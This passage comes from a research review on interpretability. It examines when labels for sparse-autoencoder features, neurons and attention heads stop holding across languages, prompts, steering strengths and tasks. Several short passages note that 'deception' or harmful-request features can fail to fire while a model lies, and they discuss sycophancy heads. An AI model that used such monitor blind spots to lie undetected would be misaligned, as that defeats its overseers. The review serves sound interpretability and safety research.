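| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

Although the features in layer 53 failed to fire roughly four times as often on Serbian as on reworded English, they still responded partly to meaning, since they failed to fire on unrelated sentences 77% to 96% of the time. Smaller models in the same family showed the same pattern. In layer 22 of Gemma-3-1B, features failed to fire 5.9% of the time on reworded English and 53.8% of the time on Serbian.

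Karne treats the absolute gaps between English and Serbian as upper bounds because the test included only features that had already fired on the English original. Some of them probably fired partly because of a particular English word or phrase, and the reworded sentence often keeps some of that wording. The Russian original has the same advantage, as a rewording of the Russian text used for selection, but the Serbian versions do not. If Karne had selected features that fire on Serbian, the Serbian miss rate would have been lower and the English one probably higher, so the real disadvantage of Serbian may be less than fourfold.

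Comparing the Cyrillic and Latin versions of the Serbian text avoids this problem, because neither was used to select the features. The words and their order are identical, but in layer 53 the features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. Selection on Russian text should have favoured the Cyrillic version, if either, because it shares Russian's alphabet.

The miss rates probably differ because the training data contains different amounts of each kind of text. English makes up 40% to 45% of the pages in a large public web crawl, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian less than 0.3%. By one estimate, Serbian web text is about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic. The miss rates follow the same order, from English to Serbian Cyrillic. This is only a correlation across four kinds of text, and Karne does not claim to have established the cause.

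It is less clear whether the features or their labels caused the misses. Karne read 60 of the missed cases. The label at least partly described the feature's top texts in 92% of them, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "mice" fired on a sentence about diabetic mice in English, Russian and Latin Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. This label names the right concept but omits the languages and scripts in which the feature detects it. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired in the same pattern on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. That sentence is hardly about emergency preparedness, so the label doesn't explain why the feature fired on it.

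Neither feature is necessarily defective, because SAE training doesn't require a feature to fire on every version of a meaning. A feature that detects mice in English is useful. It misleads people only when it is labeled "mice" and they assume the label covers every language. The label "mice, tested in English" would have been accurate.

Karne recorded activity only on the last token, so a feature counted as silent may have fired earlier in the sentence. Karne also did not check whether a more general feature fired in its place. Both limitations affect what these misses would mean for someone monitoring a model.

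### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can also be too narrow within ordinary English. The "references to coffee" feature fires on "coffin" as well. Ronge and colleagues found a similar feature whose label refers to the word "Morocco", but it responds to the letters "mor", including those in "morsel" and "morals". When they suppressed the "coff" feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", which supports the view that such features respond to strings of letters.

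Other labels are too broad. A feature labelled "words related to coffee" fired on only two of the coffee terms that the researchers tried, "frappuccino" and "arabica". *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Text written from that label did not activate the feature, which responds to code in one programming language, Dart. A second feature, labelled "third-person singular verbs", responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. *SAEExplainer* presents these cases to show the advantages of its own labelling method, so they are not a random sample.

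A label can also be too broad and too narrow at once. The feature labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" does not activate on the word "coffee" by itself. It activates on "cup of coffee", but also on "cup of poison" and "We drank poison", so it seems to respond to whatever follows "cup of" or "drank". A feature labelled as references to climate change and its impacts was active on nearly 97% of all tokens, the most extreme mismatch that Ronge and colleagues report.

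The study used hand-picked examples, so it gives no rate of bad labels. It found many labels that worked, including an abstract one for expressions of regret, mourning and sadness. It also shows that a few minutes of testing with well-chosen phrases can expose errors that the original excerpts did not.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) sorts such failures by their source. Sometimes the feature is coherent but its label omits something, such as a spelling pattern, as with "coff", or a setting, as with the film titles. In other cases the SAE is at fault, because one feature fires on unrelated texts or two features split one concept at an arbitrary boundary. A better label fixes the first kind of failure, while the second may require training a new SAE, and a single score for the label cannot distinguish the two.

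### Features that skip part of a concept

The way SAEs learn can create arbitrary boundaries between features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a feature in the model Gemma-2-2B that appears to detect words beginning with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fires instead. The model can spell "short", and a probe trained on the same activations recognises it as an S word, so the activations do contain the information. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, meaning that a general feature fails to fire on some cases because a more specific feature has taken over its role.

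The cause is the pressure to keep few entries active. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction s and "the word short" as a direction h, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. On the word "short", the activation is

x = s + h

A dictionary with one entry for s and one for h needs both to reproduce x, each at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. But the SAE can learn a single entry that points along s + h. That entry alone reproduces x exactly, at a strength equal to the length of s + h, which is √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the training penalty, whether the penalty is on the number of active entries or on their total strength. The "starts with S" entry must then be inactive on "short", because otherwise s would be counted twice.

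This saving depends on "short" always beginning with S. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four artificial properties. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE learned one correct entry for each. When they made one property occur only alongside another, the entry for the more general property stopped firing whenever the more specific one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

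Experiments on Gemma tested whether the "short" feature replaces the main "starts with S" feature when that feature doesn't fire. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with "starts with S" as the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short", which makes up the difference. Ablating it harmed the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. Ablation no longer had a significant effect once the part of its direction that points towards "starts with S" was removed.

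Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure probably misses some cases, because it counts only those in which the main feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. Absorption can happen wherever one property implies another. In an example from *SAEBench* (2025), an SAE may learn one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig".

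Top-activating texts include only cases in which the feature fired, so they cannot reveal cases in which it should have fired but didn't. A labeller who sees dogs, whales and bats will write "mammals", even if the feature fails to fire on some other mammals. The risk is greater for safety monitoring. A feature for harmful requests could fail to fire on one kind of harmful request that has its own feature, and "deception" features can fail to fire while a model lies.

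Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity. A feature's sensitivity is the share of relevant texts on which it fires. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured sensitivity without using labels, so that a bad description could not be mistaken for a bad feature. They showed a language model 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature.

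Most features had high sensitivity. The average was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 entries, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. But a good label score did not guarantee high sensitivity. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic interpretability test, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures, since people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83% of real activating texts.

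In early trials, adding the feature's automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate it. Tian and colleagues attribute this to labels that were too general. Their averages probably make SAEs look better than they are, because the team had to leave out rare features and those that need a longer stretch of text. These exclusions removed 51% of the sampled features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest.

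Combining several features can recover some of what a single feature misses, but may not recover all of it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested this on Imagenette, a set of photographs. A classifier trained on the original representation reached an F1 score of about 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for one type of SAE and 0.752 for another. The gap is large, although the comparison is not quite fair because the classifier had more supervision from labelled examples.

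### When true cases are rare

A label can also become misleading even when the feature behaves as before. Suppose a feature labelled "threats" fires on 80% of texts that contain a threat and on 1% of texts that do not. A team first tests it on messages that users have reported, of which 10% contain a threat. They then run it on ordinary conversations, of which 0.1% contain one.

| In 10,000 texts | Reported messages | Ordinary conversations |
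|---|---|---|
| Texts with a threat | 1,000 | 10 |
| Firings on threats | 800 | 8 |
| Texts without a threat | 9,000 | 9,990 |
| Firings on other texts | 90 | about 100 |
| Share of firings that are right | 90% | 7% |

The general formula is

share right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of texts that contain a threat, s is the rate at which the feature fires on those texts, and f is the rate at which it fires on all others. Only p differs between the two columns. In the reported messages, "threats" fairly describes what a firing means. In ordinary conversation, more than nine in ten firings are on texts without a threat, and someone who looked through them might reasonably label the feature differently.

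At these rates, more than half of the firings are wrong whenever fewer than about 1.2% of texts contain a threat. For 90% of firings to be right again in ordinary conversation, the team would need a feature that fires on only about one in 11,000 harmless texts, instead of one in 100. A test set with equal numbers of threats and other texts would not reveal this problem, because nearly 99% of the firings in it would be right.

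Missed cases are harder to notice than false alarms. Suppose the reported messages now come from speakers of another language, and the feature catches 56% of threats instead of 80%. In 10,000 messages it fires correctly 560 times and wrongly 90 times, so 86% of its firings are right, almost the same as before. But it now misses 440 threats instead of 200. A team that reads only the messages on which the feature fires would barely notice the change. To find the missed threats, they would have to read messages on which it did not fire.

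## When the same feature has different effects on the output

The fourth assumption of label reuse is that a component has the same effects in a new context as in the old one. A label based on the texts that activate a component is not direct evidence for this, because the effects depend on how later layers combine the component's activation with the rest of the prompt. Since 2023, several groups have intervened on labelled neurons and features in many prompts, at different strengths and in combination.

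### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL based on the texts that activated them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring labels. The labels were only moderately accurate even as descriptions of inputs. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the sentences that fitted its label, and only 50% of the texts that activated it fitted the label.

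Huang and colleagues then used activation patching to test whether groups of neurons affect the output in the way their labels suggest. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons carry the year, giving them the values they had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The tests used tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons with the relevant label changed the answer about as often as randomly chosen neurons did, and only neurons with labels about numbers changed it more often.

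When the team instead picked neurons whose activation closely tracked the relevant words in the test prompts, the interventions worked far more often. But these interventions still changed hundreds of neurons at once, and the team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour. A label on one GPT-2 XL neuron may therefore fail to predict an intervention's effect because a single neuron is too small a unit. SAE features are supposed to be better units, but their labels have a similar problem.

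*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares labels made from a feature's inputs with labels made from its outputs. A language model's last step gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. One output-based method multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that produces these scores, then has a language model describe the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The other forces the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and describes the tokens whose scores change most.

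Each label went through two tests. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, the model was steered with the labelled feature and with two random ones, and a judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of features in Gemma-2-2B, labels from activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, while labels from the two output methods passed 55% and 57% of the time. Labels from activating texts usually scored highest on the input test. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests, although the output test is noisy.

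One feature activates mainly on sentences about business and competition and raises the scores of words about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" is a good label on its own, because the feature seems to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". To see how common such cases are, researchers compared the input-based and output-based labels of 100 features by hand. The two labels matched for 41 features. For 23, each label described a different part of what the feature does, and for another 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based one. For the remaining 13, the two labels had no clear connection. The sample contained only labels that had passed both tests, so bad labelling alone does not explain these differences.

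A feature can also respond clearly to something and be nearly useless for producing it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov describe a feature that activates strongly on "primary". Steering with it does not make the model write about primary things. At high strength, the model repeats "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school". They call this an input feature and distinguish it from output features, which change the text coherently. Leaving out features with weak output effects made SAE steering two to three times as good.

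Two later papers also found that activation-based evidence is a weak guide to steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for producing it. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how interpretable SAEs are and how well they steer. If there are no ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs also steers better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation disappeared when the study kept only features that strongly change the model's next-token predictions.

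### Removing one feature in many contexts

A feature with a known effect in one prompt may still have a different effect in the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this by removing the same active feature in up to 64 contexts and comparing the changes in the output scores. The effect of removing feature j in context c is

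Δⱼ(c) = φ(h − fⱼdⱼ) − φ(h)

Here h is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, and fⱼ and dⱼ are the feature's strength and direction, as before. The function φ runs the rest of the model on the prompt and returns a score for every token. Both terms start from the reconstruction, so the SAE's errors do not count as an effect of the feature. The change to the activation, −fⱼdⱼ, always points in the same direction, so if the resulting changes in the scores point in different directions, the later layers must be the cause.

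Hoang and colleagues measured how well the effects agree by scaling each one to length 1 and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts. The average is 1 if every removal changes the scores in the same direction, near 0 if the changes are unrelated, and negative if they tend to oppose one another. They also tested for other patterns, such as effects that vary but stay within a few dimensions.

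The experiments used three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features, on the activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A ReLU SAE penalises the total strength of the active features, and a TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest. A Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE limits the average number of active features and trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

Hoang and colleagues expected two kinds of feature, which they named after programming concepts, to behave differently. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, just as a pointer in a program stores a value's location rather than the value itself.

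They looked for pointer-like features with four tasks:

- **Copying.** The prompt contains a string of random words followed by a target word. The string appears again later, and the model must repeat the target.
- **Labelling.** The prompt assigns an arbitrary label to certain pairs of words, and the model must give the label when a pair reappears among distracting words.
- **Rule completion.** The prompt states rules about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model must apply them to a new name.
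- **Translation.** The prompt gives examples of translated words, and the model must translate another one. This task also needs vocabulary that the model learned in training, so the researchers treat it as mixed.

The researchers selected features that were active in at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently active across different prompts, which gave 4 to 78 features per task and SAE. To find value-like features, they used questions about which country a city is in and searched for features that could change the model's answer about the country without changing its answers about other facts, such as the language spoken there.

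The table shows how they classified the effects. It leaves out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts, and counts a pointer-like feature once for each task in which it qualified.

| How the effects vary | Pointer-like, all SAEs (239) | Value-like, ReLU (7,715) | Value-like, TopK (1,167) | Value-like, Matryoshka (1,750) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
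| Opposite directions, or a few distinct ones | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Spread over many dimensions | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| No class fitted | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |

Hardly any feature changed the output scores in the same direction every time. For example, removing a "France" feature might raise the score of "Japan" in one prompt and of "Spanish" in another, depending on what kind of word should come next. Among the features that fitted a class, 74 of the 80 pointer-like ones (92.5%) had effects spread over many dimensions, compared with 55% of the value-like ones. The effects of most of the remaining value-like features stayed within a few dimensions.

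These percentages probably overstate the inconsistency. The method scales every effect to the same length and discards only those that are practically zero, so a feature that barely affects the output can look inconsistent. The ReLU set is likely to contain many such features, since the search selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary. The study also covers only one layer of one fairly small model.

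### When a constant function changes different words

A more serious objection is that a feature can do the same thing in every prompt and still be measured as having many different effects. In a prompt where the right answer is "apple", removing a feature that copies perfectly might lower the score of "apple" by one point and change nothing else. In a prompt where the answer is "car", removing it would lower the score of "car" by one point. The two changes affect different tokens, so their cosine similarity is 0. Over 50 prompts with 50 different answers, the effects point in 50 unrelated directions, and the method classes them as spread over many dimensions.

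Hoang and colleagues also make this point, and use it to explain why the pointer-like features look so scattered. Their other results fit the explanation. For all four tasks and all three SAEs, removing all the features selected for a task at once reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random features with similar activity. In the largest contrast for the labelling task, removing nine TopK features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing the random sets left it at 93.6% on average. Some features also qualified for several tasks with quite different formats, as one would expect if they support a general operation.

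This evidence is about groups, however, and does not show that any single feature copies consistently. To test that, one could measure the effect relative to the prompt, by checking whether removal always lowers the score of whichever word the prompt calls for. (Attention heads need a similar test, since their influence can also change with the task.)

The results therefore count against labels that describe a fixed change in the output, such as "makes the model say France", and against plans to steer an operation like copying by adding the same direction in every prompt. The experiment did not test labels for what activates a feature, so the results don't count against those. The results are also compatible with labels for operations, such as "copies the word that followed last time", though these labels still need direct evidence. The label "France" can be accurate for a feature that supports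 "France" in one sentence and "French" in another, but a team that reuses the label can't infer from it which words will change.

### The same direction at different strengths

Context includes the strength of an intervention as well as the prompt, and researchers often confirm a label by steering at a single strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined a feature they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" in the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B. The texts that activated it most strongly often began with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They multiplied the feature's direction by a coefficient and added it to the activations while the model answered eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?". For comparison, the activations had an average length of about 1,580.

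| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| Replies without heavy repetition | 29% | 90% | 93% | 13% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer whether the direction was added or subtracted. If the label described the feature's effect, adding more of the direction should have produced more disclaimers, or at least no fewer. At +500 the model often adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher and described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these replies also kept repeating the same phrases (second row), so the change of voice came with considerable damage to the text.

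A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a coefficient of −200, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written mainly as "we" instead of "I" rose from 6% to 100%. The text was as varied as normal, and 89% of the replies had no heavy repetition. Someone who had only added this feature's direction at moderate strength would have seen the disclaimers continue and had no reason to expect the switch to "we".

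The Qwen label may also have been wrong from the start. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen later gave the feature's top texts to two language-model labellers without showing them the original label. Both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. From that description, one could have predicted the philosopher's voice quite well. The original label came from the study's own set of model replies rather than a broad body of text, so a more varied sample might have corrected it without any steering.

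To find out how common such switches are, the researchers screened the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished replies in the model's characteristic philosophical style, including the ones they had already studied. They generated 12,000 texts at five steering coefficients. The rule they had fixed in advance flagged one feature, but steering it produced strings of disconnected words, so the screen found no new case.

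This null result is hard to interpret. The rule required a feature's typical words to become rarer while the text stayed coherent, and the "AI self-disclaimer" feature failed it because its typical words became more common. Qwen also starts to repeat itself at the strengths that change its style, which leaves few coherent texts in which a switch could appear. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore give no estimate of how common switches are. Their evidence is one clear case in Gemma and one partial case in Qwen.

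The screen did show that the usual checks on steered text can miss broken output. A common kind of automatic check looks for very short outputs and for the same word or character repeated many times in a row. It found no breakdown in some sets of outputs whose vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. Another check measures how predictable the steered text is to the original model, which tends to favour repetition because repeated phrases are easy to predict. If a label is confirmed by steering with only these checks, the evidence for it may come from broken text.

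### Effects on other concepts

A feature can change other things even at a strength where it has its intended effect. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences that varied in four known ways: active or passive voice, present or past tense, sentiment, and subject area. They trained SAEs on the activations of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and found that most features carried information about only one of the four concepts. Each concept was spread over many features, and it usually took about ten features to recover a concept fully.

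One would expect such features to steer cleanly. To test this, the team took the feature most correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed. They scored each feature by

selectivity = change in the intended concept / total change in the other concepts

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model. The intended concept did change, but the other concepts together changed more, even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the SAE's training data. Because the score adds up all the side effects, many small ones can produce a low value. Some individual features did better, with a selectivity of up to 1.29.

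If the team whose assistant apologises too much subtracts a feature that responds only to apologies, the assistant's tone or tense could still change. Suppressing a "deception" feature to make a model more honest carries the same risk. The size of the risk in ordinary use is uncertain, because the sentences came from a simple artificial grammar and the steering was strong. Part of the disturbance may also come from choosing features by their activations, which Arad and colleagues found to be a poor way to choose features for steering.

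### Features that matter only in combination

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the changes that the two features caused separately, which suggests that one could test features individually and add up the results. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked at the text that a model writes and found that individual tests can miss a large joint effect.

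The researchers used three Qwen features labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". When they subtracted any one of them at a coefficient of −500, the model could still do ordinary tasks, such as writing a recipe or explaining how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three at that coefficient, the model often kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented words and codes. One recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". A strict automatic test found such codes in 7 of 72 outputs.

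Subtracting three directions disturbs the activations more than subtracting one, and any disturbance of that size might have had the same result. The researchers therefore subtracted 50 random directions, one at a time, at a strength that changed the length and angle of the activations about as much as subtracting the three had. The test flagged 6 of 2,400 outputs, and three of the six contained only ordinary expressions such as "fiscal year (FY)". They also tried five other sets of three features that are active on everyday tasks, and found no codes in 360 outputs. Instead, between 8% and 54% of each set's outputs broke down in simpler ways, mainly by repeating words, compared with 4% for the original three.

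It is less certain that the combination of features matters, rather than the total strength of the subtraction. Subtracting the "philosophy of mind" feature alone at twice the coefficient, which disturbs the activations about as much as subtracting all three together, produced codes in 1 of 90 outputs. That is well below the 7 of 72 for all three, but the counts are small and the confidence intervals overlap slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three features ruined 5 of 24 outputs on everyday tasks, and subtracting one of them at a matching strength ruined 3 of 24. Much of the joint effect in Llama may therefore come from the larger disturbance.

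The output can collapse when several features are subtracted together, even if their effects simply add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right word leads its nearest rival by 5 points and that subtracting each feature reduces the lead by 2. The lead is 3 after one subtraction and 1 after two, so the most likely word stays the same. After the third, the rival is ahead by 1 point and the model writes something else. Someone who tested each feature separately and read only the text would conclude that none of them matters for recipes, even though the scores would have shown a 2-point drop in each test.

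## When attention heads and circuits change role between tasks

An attention head named for its role in one task may play a different role in another, much as a feature's effect varies with the prompt. Some of a head's weights determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and the rest determine what information it carries over from them. Although these weights stay the same between tasks, a change in the text can make the head attend to different tokens and move different information.

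### How heads got their names

Researchers named the name movers while studying sentences in which one person gives something to another, and induction heads while studying repeated text. If a passage contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head at the second "A" attends to the token that followed the first one and copies it, so the model predicts "B". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at each token which token came before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described this mechanism in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Researchers often look for induction heads with repeated strings of random tokens, where meaning can't help the model. Successor heads, which Gould and colleagues described in *Successor Heads* (2024), turn an item in an ordered series into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday".

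In each case, researchers started with a behaviour, searched for heads that produce it, and named the heads after it. This is a sensible way to explain the behaviour, but it doesn't show what else the heads do.

### Names that turned out to be partial

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention layer outputs of GPT-2 small and examined the features to which each of the model's 144 heads contributed most. They estimated that about 90% of the heads do at least two unrelated tasks. Head 10.2, for example, helps to copy numbers from earlier in the text and to complete web addresses. The percentage depends on what counts as a separate task, but most heads would still have multiple tasks under a moderately different definition.

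Heads named for one function can also perform others. Gould and colleagues found that a successor head in one of the Pythia models also completes acronyms, which has nothing to do with counting. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used only the weights to calculate which tokens a head would promote if it attended to each token in the vocabulary, then compared the results with a list of known relations. They found that the name movers implement many relations besides copying names. This method doesn't establish how often the model uses each relation, because weights only show what a head would do with a given token.

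Some of these names were too narrow, while others left out a separate job. If a name mover also copies colours, the wider label "copies the word it attends to" covers both cases, and the head has not really changed role. The successor head needs two labels and a way to tell which applies, because no similar rewording covers both the next weekday and the first letter of an acronym.

### Where the names carry over

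There is also good evidence for reuse. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared the name task with one in which the prompt lists several coloured objects and the model must give the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 medium, the circuits for the two tasks shared about 78% of their heads. The model often gave the colour of the wrong object. In the name task, certain middle-layer heads prevent this mistake by steering the later heads away from the wrong name. The researchers adjusted four middle-layer heads so that the colour circuit behaved like the name circuit, and accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

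This is a strong result because the researchers used the roles found in one task to work out how to repair another. It also shows a limit, since the heads were present in both tasks but, without the adjustment, did not do for colours what they did for names. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) that the 78% comes from one circuit per task and counts whole heads, without checking whether the same connections between them matter.

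They also describe two other cases of reuse. When Llama-2 7B reasoned step by step, heads that researchers had picked out for induction alone retained over 90% of accuracy on the other parts of the reasoning, such as making decisions. In Gemma 2B, circuits that match a verb to its subject were consistent between English and Spanish.

How well a head's role carries over to a new task may depend on the kind of role. When a prompt gives worked examples of a task, the model has to recognise the kind of answer required (say, "positive" or "negative") and learn which inputs go with which answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied the heads behind each step in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention Head Analysis*. Task-recognition heads found on one dataset mostly mattered on others too, while task-learning heads varied between datasets, so it is safer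 to reuse a label for a task-recognition head than one for a task-learning head.

When behaviours share heads, it can also be hard to name a head after just one of them. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined three modes of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and found that they use largely the same heads. One mode had no dedicated head, even though adding a few directions to the activations produced nearly all of its behaviour. Calling one of the shared heads a "sycophancy head" would not specify which mode it supports.

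### Many circuits for a single task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a single task has a single circuit, using a pure copying task. The model sees five words, then a sixth, then ten distracting words, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed condition, and drew three separate samples for each.

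For every sample, an automated search started with all the connections between the model's components and deleted those whose removal barely changed the output. The search produced 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The circuits looked quite different. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined connections, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. This gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. A researcher who had extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words could have concluded that the model uses separate mechanisms for them, and labelled the connections accordingly.

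To test whether the differences mattered, the team ran each circuit on the other bands. In the largest model, the circuits averaged 88% accuracy on words from their own band and 86% on the rest, and the gap was similarly small in the other models. In every model but the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions accounted for almost all of the circuits' performance. In those four models, the team also replaced activations at the last token with activations from another band, and the model gave the other text's answer at least 94% of the time.

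To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers in which a cue at the start of the prompt selects one of two rules. Under one rule the model must copy from the prompt, and under the other it must ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. They kept six models in which separate tests had confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The circuits in these models reached 99.9% accuracy on their own rule and only 57.7% on the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms, at least in a small model built to have them.

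Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many sets of connections that each carry out the same computation. They call the misleading appearance of separate mechanisms "phantom specialization". A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave a similar result. The evidence is limited to two simple tasks and one family of models, and the circuits do not distinguish between positions in the text. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words did better on common words (92.1%) than circuits from common words did on rarer ones (71.7%), probably because the circuits from rarer words contain more connections.

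Finding a component in a circuit through a single search is therefore weak evidence about its role. Depending on the model, between 27% and 79% of connections appeared in only one or two of the three samples from the same band. The usual way of scoring circuits hides this because it keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search had deleted. In the largest model, the connections common to all conditions reached 12.4% accuracy alone and 97.4% under the usual scoring. A list of heads can thus look like a nearly complete explanation even when it omits most of the relevant connections.

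The labels of individual heads were more stable. The team gave each head one of four roles based on its attention in the copying task, and the roles agreed across samples for 77% to 87% of heads. Most of these roles say little, though. In the largest model, 67% of heads were "sinks", which put much of their attention on a marker at the start of the text, and 27% were "diffuse", with no clear pattern. If someone assigned the four labels at random in the same proportions, two samples would still agree for about 52% of heads:

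0.672² + 0.266² + 0.044² + 0.018² ≈ 0.52

Agreement of 77% to 87% is well above that, but it concerns repeated samples of one task, so it doesn't show whether a head keeps its role in a different task. The heads that matter most for copying were the most dependable. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended to the answer in the way that defines an induction head belonged to the part of the circuit that every condition shared.

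A head can also keep its role while its internal signals change. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced the name task prompt by prompt and found that a name mover can still move the name while carrying entirely different internal signals for different sentence templates. An intervention on the signal found with one template could therefore fail with another, even though the head's label is right for both.

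### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence for a head's role:

- **Necessity.** Removing the head damages the model's performance on the task.
- **Readability**, which Quirke calls decodability. A probe can tell from the head's output what the prompt asks for.
- **Repair.** After the head's removal, putting back its original output on the same prompt undoes the damage.
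- **Transfer.** Moving the head's output from one prompt into another makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation.

Of the four tests, only the transfer test checks whether the head's output keeps its supposed meaning in a new context. Quirke wanted to know whether heads that pass the other three also pass this one.

The study used three open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The questions were about arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 of each kind. Quirke first searched for heads whose removal harmed one kind of question much more than the others. A control set of factual questions brought the total to 18 combinations of model and question type, and the search found a cleanly selective set of five heads in 13 of them. Probes trained on the output of such sets identified the kind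 of question with 76% to 93% accuracy.

Qwen's clock-time questions looked like a promising case. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 85% less likely. The largest drop for any other kind of question was 0.486. For one head in the first layer, restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 6%. This head therefore has most of its effect while the model reads the question, which is when one would expect a signal for "add" or "subtract" to appear.

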